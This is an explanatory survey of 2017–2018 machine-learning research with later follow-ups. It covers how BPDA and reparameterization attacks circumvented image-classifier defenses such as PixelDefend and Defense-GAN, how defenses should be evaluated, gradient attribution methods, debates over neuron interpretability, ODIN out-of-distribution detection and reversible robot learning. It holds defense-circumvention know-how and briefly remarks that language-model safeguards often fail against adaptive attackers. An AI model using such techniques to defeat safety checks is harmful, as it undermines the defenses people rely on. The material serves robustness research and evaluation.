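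Gradients can vanish or explode in PixelDefend's purification step because the backward pass multiplies slopes along a long chain. If each of 3,072 steps, one for every value in a CIFAR-10 image, multiplied the gradient by 0.99, it would shrink to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size. With a factor of 1.01, it would grow about 2 × 10¹³ times. BPDA avoids the chain by treating purification, on the backward pass, as a step that leaves the image unchanged. This attack cut accuracy to 9%, and combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

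Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, is similar but uses a generator, which turns a list of numbers into an image. The defense searches for the list whose image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead of the input. Samangouei and colleagues computed gradients through the whole search, but their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the input.

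Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealized version by reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable whose gradients behave well. They searched directly over z for an image close to the original that the classifier got wrong:

min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

L is low when the attack succeeds, and c sets the weight of success relative to closeness to the original image. The generator can already produce the attack's image, so a perfect Defense-GAN would leave it unchanged. The attacker therefore needs to differentiate through the generator only once, not through the defense's whole search. The method always succeeded, with an average change 1.46 times as large as that needed to fool an undefended network.

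This attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose imperfect search did not return the same image and so removed the adversarial change. A separate BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 55%. That result is somewhat weaker because the attack could make large changes, with an L2 length of up to about 4, which is more than the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's lecture. Defense-GAN's central idea failed, but its imperfect search preserved some of its measured robustness, an effect its designers had not intended.

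### Results for all nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in two of the nine defenses, Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and Na and colleagues' Cascade Adversarial Training. Cascade Adversarial Training adds adversarial examples made against a first network to the training data of a second. The second network also trains on single-step examples, which take little compute to make, with a penalty that keeps its outputs for clean and altered images close together.

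| Defense | Dataset | Bound | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0%* |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2, normalized) | 0%* |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0%* |
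| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9%* |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2, normalized) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade Adversarial Training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |

\* The authors also proposed combining the defense with adversarial training, but the figure is for the defense alone.

The paper's text gives 16% for Cascade Adversarial Training and a bound of 0.05 for the input transformations, but its table gives different figures for both.

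Cascade Adversarial Training met its claims because they were modest. Na and colleagues had already run a strong attack and reported the low accuracy that remained. Madry and colleagues' method kept over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation bound.

One could object to the results marked with asterisks, because a combined defense might be stronger than either part. In the slides for their talk, Athalye and Carlini acknowledged that they had usually not tested the combination. But in the two cases they did report, thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse and PixelDefend added nothing to it.

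### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make researchers suspect their own evaluation:

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
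3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely, so the attack must be at fault. Defense-GAN and LID both showed this sign.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the bound, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. Raising the bound does not raise the success rate.

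Madry and colleagues had run all of these checks. Passing them doesn't prove a defense is sound, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case.

An attack that uses no gradients is a more direct check. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented one at the same conference, the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's label for each image. The attacker starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes small random steps that tend to bring it closer to the original photograph, keeping each new image only if the model still gets it wrong. Flat or broken gradients don't hinder this search, so if it finds smaller changes than PGD does on the same model, PGD was probably failing because of the gradient.

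If the Boundary Attack fails against a defense, that is only weak evidence that the defense is robust. The attack can take a very large number of queries, and a randomized defense may give the same image different labels, which makes the attack's test after each step unreliable. The attack also looks for a small L2 change, so it doesn't directly test a claim about an L-infinity bound.

### The dispute over the counts

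Athalye posted the results online three days after the conference announced its decisions, according to *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix* (Simonite, 2018). The speed helped the work get attention, but the first version claimed too much. Its abstract described a study of "all defenses" accepted to ICLR 2018 and reported obfuscated gradients in 7 of 8. The study had left out the two papers with certificates and the one on black-box attacks. The final version covers "non-certified white-box-secure defenses" and reports obfuscated gradients in 7 of 9. The attacks circumvented six of those seven completely and one partially.

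The total number of defense papers also varies by source. Simonite counted 11 papers on defending against attacks or detecting them. The final paper accounts for 12 (nine studied and three left out), and the slides give 13. These differences affect how common the problem looks, but not the result for any single defense.

The researchers who proposed the defenses mostly did not contest the attacks in public. Bo Li, a co-author of the LID paper, told WIRED that the attack "shows that there are some problems we need to take into account". Zachary Lipton, a co-author of the pruning paper, had not studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defense. Google declined to comment on thermometer encoding, and Song declined to comment because the analysis was under review. Athalye and Carlini said they had first reproduced each defense's claims against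 the original, weaker attacks, and they published their code. In July 2018, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave their paper one of its two best paper awards.

### Whether evaluation improved

Athalye and Carlini noted that evaluation took up about half of most of the defense papers. Despite this effort, the evaluations missed the flaws because the authors mainly ran existing attacks, or attacks that their own defense happened to disable. According to the slides, the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". That requires an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defense and is trying to break it.

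Researchers should also combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools a network on half the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half, the lower of the two accuracies is 50%, but an attacker who can choose between the attacks for each image reduces accuracy to 0%. AutoAttack, which later became a standard test, combines attacks this way.

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye, Madry, Goodfellow and others published joint guidelines for evaluating defenses. The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but robustness did not improve as much. In 2020 researchers circumvented all thirteen of the newer defenses they attacked, which came from leading conferences, and greatly reduced their accuracy. Most of these defenses had already been tested with an adaptive attack, but not a strong enough one. Carlini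 has since said that he has broken over 30 published defenses.

Re-evaluation still changes results, though sometimes by much less. The adapted attack on a MeanSparse model lowered robust accuracy by about 3 points, whereas BPDA lowered it by 50 points for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of defense, since the leading models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training rather than a layer that blocks gradients. Similarly, language model safeguards that stop known attacks often fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

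## Interpretability, unfamiliar inputs and safe exploration

Many attempts to explain a network start with the same gradients that attackers use to fool one. An attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a model's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, scores each pixel by the size of the output's gradient with respect to that pixel.

There is no known correct attribution map to check a given map against. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that when a map looks wrong, either the method or the model may be at fault, and that people favor maps that match their expectations. For example, a map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network relied on the grass.

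Attribution methods can be tested against rules that any correct method must obey, instead of being judged by eye. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients break this rule. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it produced the entire output. Attackers encounter the same flatness when a defense masks its gradients.

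### A linear model with a misleading picture

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) begins with a linear model simple enough for anyone to work out what the explanation should be. Each input is a pair of numbers, (y + e, e), where y is the signal and e is noise. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since (y + e) − e = y. A picture of the weights gives both numbers equal prominence, even though the second is only noise. The signal lies along (1, 0), because only the first number changes when y does.

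The weights point in a different direction from the signal because they have to cancel the noise. If the input were (y + e, 2e), the correct weights would be (1, −½), even though the signal's direction would be unchanged. The weights alone therefore don't determine the signal's direction. Multiplying each weight by its input, as several popular methods do in effect, doesn't help either. With y = 0.5 and e = 2, the scores are 2.5 and −2, but the signal contributed 0.5 and 0.

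The remedy is to estimate the direction from data:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

If the noise is independent of the signal, this gives (1, 0) in the example. For networks with ReLUs, Kindermans and colleagues estimated two directions per neuron, one for inputs that activate it and one for the rest. PatternNet runs the gradient's backward pass with these directions in place of the weights to produce a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution uses the product of the weights and directions instead, and produces a score for each pixel.

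The researchers tested this on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. They first used linear regression to measure how much of a neuron's output could be recovered from the part of the input that each method discarded as noise. In the higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions, while the learned directions did much better. The researchers had fitted the learned directions to this criterion, though on separate images, so their second test is better evidence. In that test, they covered 9 × 9 patches of an image with each patch's average color, starting with the highest-scoring patch. The network's confidence fell fastest when PatternAttribution chose the order.

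The weights still correctly show how the output depends on each input. Raising the second number by 1 lowers the output by 1, and a model that ignored that number would get y wrong, but a score of zero doesn't show this. Kindermans and colleagues accepted that a saliency map shows how a network extracts the signal, but not what the signal is.

### When different methods give the same answer

Ancona and colleagues used an investment example to distinguish local from global attribution. In it, capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. A local attribution gives the rates, 1.05 and 10, which are what someone should look at when deciding where to put the next dollar. A global attribution gives the amount each investment contributed to the final sum. If the investments were $100,000 and $1,000, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000,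 which reverses the ranking.

They compared five global methods. With a baseline of zero, these compute the following:

| Method | Score for input xᵢ |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | xᵢ times the gradient at x |
| Integrated Gradients | xᵢ times the average gradient on the straight line from zero to x |
| ε-LRP | xᵢ times a modified gradient, with f(z)/z in place of the slope of each activation function f |
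| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | The same, with (f(z) − f(z₀))/(z − z₀), where z₀ is the unit's value at the baseline |
| Occlusion-1 | The drop in output after setting xᵢ alone to zero |

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT were originally defined as layer-by-layer rules for passing credit backward. The paper derives formulas for both, which make it easy to see where the methods overlap. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is exactly its slope, so ε-LRP and Gradient × Input are the same method on a ReLU network. ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no additive biases and f(0) = 0. On a linear model, all five methods are equivalent. Two heat maps may therefore match because the methods perform the same calculation, in which case their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

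The paper introduced Sensitivity-n to compare the methods where they differ. A method satisfies it if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. None of the five methods can satisfy this for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For example, suppose the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so each should score 1. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. The scores can't meet both requirements because one number per feature can't describe an interaction between features.

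The researchers therefore measured how closely the scores tracked the drops, using 100 random sets of features for each input and each n. Occlusion-1 was best for very small sets and got worse as n grew. Integrated Gradients did better on large sets, and DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well except in networks that multiply signals together. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a set of pixels raised or lowered the output. A weakness of the test is that an image with many pixels set to zero is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the image being unfamiliar.

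### How a negation changes a phrase

Interactions matter most in language. In one of the conference's talks, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, presented contextual decomposition, which scores whole phrases. It works on LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a running state. At each word the state updates as

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where gₜ is the proposed new content, the gate iₜ sets how much of it to add, the gate fₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates depend on both the current word and the earlier ones, so these products are where words affect each other.

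The method picks a phrase and splits the state into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which involves any other word. It first breaks each gate into a sum of contributions. For tanh(y₁ + y₂), the share of y₁ is the average of its effect when added first and when added second:

½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

It then multiplies out the products, putting terms built only from the phrase into β and mixed terms into γ. After the last word, applying the classifier's weights to β gives the phrase's score.

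Murdoch and colleagues isolated the effect of a negation by scoring the full phrase and subtracting the scores of its two parts. If "isn't" scored −1, "a bad film" −2 and the whole phrase +1, the interaction would be +4. On movie reviews, these interaction scores clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative.

Contextual decomposition also handled mixed sentiment better. In "used to be my favorite", earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, while contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. In reviews where a long passage went against the overall verdict, Integrated Gradients gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well scores separate positive from negative passages, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, and the next-best method, Gradient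 × Input, reached 0.61.

These comparisons assume that "favorite" should count as positive even here. A negative score is defensible if it is meant to measure the word's effect on this particular prediction, since deleting "favorite" might remove the complaint. The split between β and γ also involves a convention. The two always add up to the full state, but *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the method only approximates a word's effect, because words interact nonlinearly.

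### Explanations of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a much cruder check in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and explained its outputs again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the explanations should have changed completely, but they looked much the same and were also similar by numerical measures. The team conjectured that low-level features such as edges dominate the explanations, and that a network's architecture largely determines those features before any training. An explanation could therefore look right without reflecting what the network has learned.

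Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the result came from how the team had computed rank correlations and displayed the maps. They dealt only with Integrated Gradients, and said they were not showing that such methods are trustworthy. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient term by the input, and Ancona and colleagues had already wondered how much of the sharpness of such maps came from the original image. Adebayo and colleagues addressed the reply in a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop version later in 2018. The two sides disagreed about how much the maps changed, but neither defended a method whose output ignores what the network has learned.

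### What single neurons reveal

Another way to explain a network is to study its neurons one at a time. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied how much networks depend on single directions, meaning the activity of one unit or of a weighted combination of units. They fixed units at zero, one after another in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training data. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map, the output of one filter across the image, as a unit.

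They expected memorization to use more of a network's capacity, so that losing any given unit would do more damage. To force memorization, they shuffled some of the training labels. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were removed than those trained on true labels, and were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and correct labels, the five that generalized best also withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst. Across 192 more networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This robustness might therefore help in choosing a model without a test set, though the team had tried this only on small datasets.

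They then asked whether the units that look most meaningful are the ones that matter. Their selectivity index was

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for its favorite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. It is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. The index barely predicted the damage from removing a unit on MNIST (a correlation of 0.095), and on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units might mislead.

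The index measures selectivity for individual classes, not for features that several classes share. A unit that detected fur perfectly, with activity 1 for four furry classes out of ten and 0 for the other six, would have an index of only 0.5, although its function would be obvious. Morcos and colleagues stated that they had not measured selectivity for features.

That gap matters for a debate that reopened in 2026. Many researchers had given up trying to interpret individual neurons in language models because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which they called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express the first one's activity as a larger set of features. In October 2026 Cammarata,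 who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function, and about another 7% had two related functions. Cammarata added that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

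A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

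These two figures don't confirm each other, because Cammarata counted neuron poles and Shone and Dunlap counted individual neuron firings. Neither figure contradicts the 2018 selectivity result, since a neuron can have one clear function and still be dispensable. The old and new findings on importance are roughly consistent, as Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Cammarata recommends studying neurons directly, whereas Morcos and colleagues doubted that studying selective units one by one was a good way to understand a network. But their evidence came from image classifiers and a test of class selectivity, so it is weak grounds for rejecting Cammarata's approach in language models.

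The disagreement over superposition is sharper. Cammarata had helped argue for it, partly by citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons.

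Even if every neuron in a language model has a readable label, an explanation of one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion to the essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The inneratom-ai team (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. The share needed per word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

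Some experts remain unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models' inner workings at under 0.01%. Later measurements by Tigges and colleagues partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain how neurons work together. The neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that using neurons to steer a model's behavior works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

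### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any input, often with high confidence. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which makes two changes to the usual confidence score to flag inputs that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. It does not require retraining the network.

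The first is temperature scaling. A network turns its raw outputs f₁ … f_N into probabilities with the softmax function, and ODIN divides them by a large number T beforehand:

S = exp(f_max/T) / Σ exp(fᵢ/T)

Without the division, the top probability is often so close to 1 that it barely distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With a large T, the score S is roughly (1/N)(1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T), so it ranks images by how far the top output is above the average. The scores are then all near 1/N, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that they may no longer be meaningful as probabilities.

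ODIN's second change applies FGSM in reverse, moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top score. The score tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

Liang and colleagues set the detection threshold so that a DenseNet accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. With the ordinary confidence score, it also accepted 34.7% of images from Tiny-ImageNet. Their method, ODIN, cut this to 4.3%. This test used ordinary photographs from one other dataset and did not include images that an attacker had designed to get past the detector.

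ODIN also needed examples of unfamiliar images to tune its settings, even though it was meant to detect inputs that nobody had anticipated. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) aimed to remove this requirement. Later work still refers to the original method, and *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) presents its two steps as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning to undo

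A robot that learns by trial and error can get into situations it can't get out of, and someone then has to put everything back before the next attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, at the same time. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns the robot to its starting state.

The reset policy's value function estimates how well that policy will do from a given state, taking uncertainty into account. If the forward policy is about to enter a state from which a reset looks unlikely to succeed, the system aborts the attempt and hands control to the reset policy. In the experiments, this method greatly reduced the number of manual resets and led to fewer irreversible actions. It also produced a curriculum automatically.

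The method reduces irreversible mistakes but can't rule them out, because the agent has to learn from experience which states it can recover from. Reversibility is also only a partial stand-in for safety. A robot arm can return to its starting position after hitting a person, and a robot that cuts wood has to do something it can't undo.
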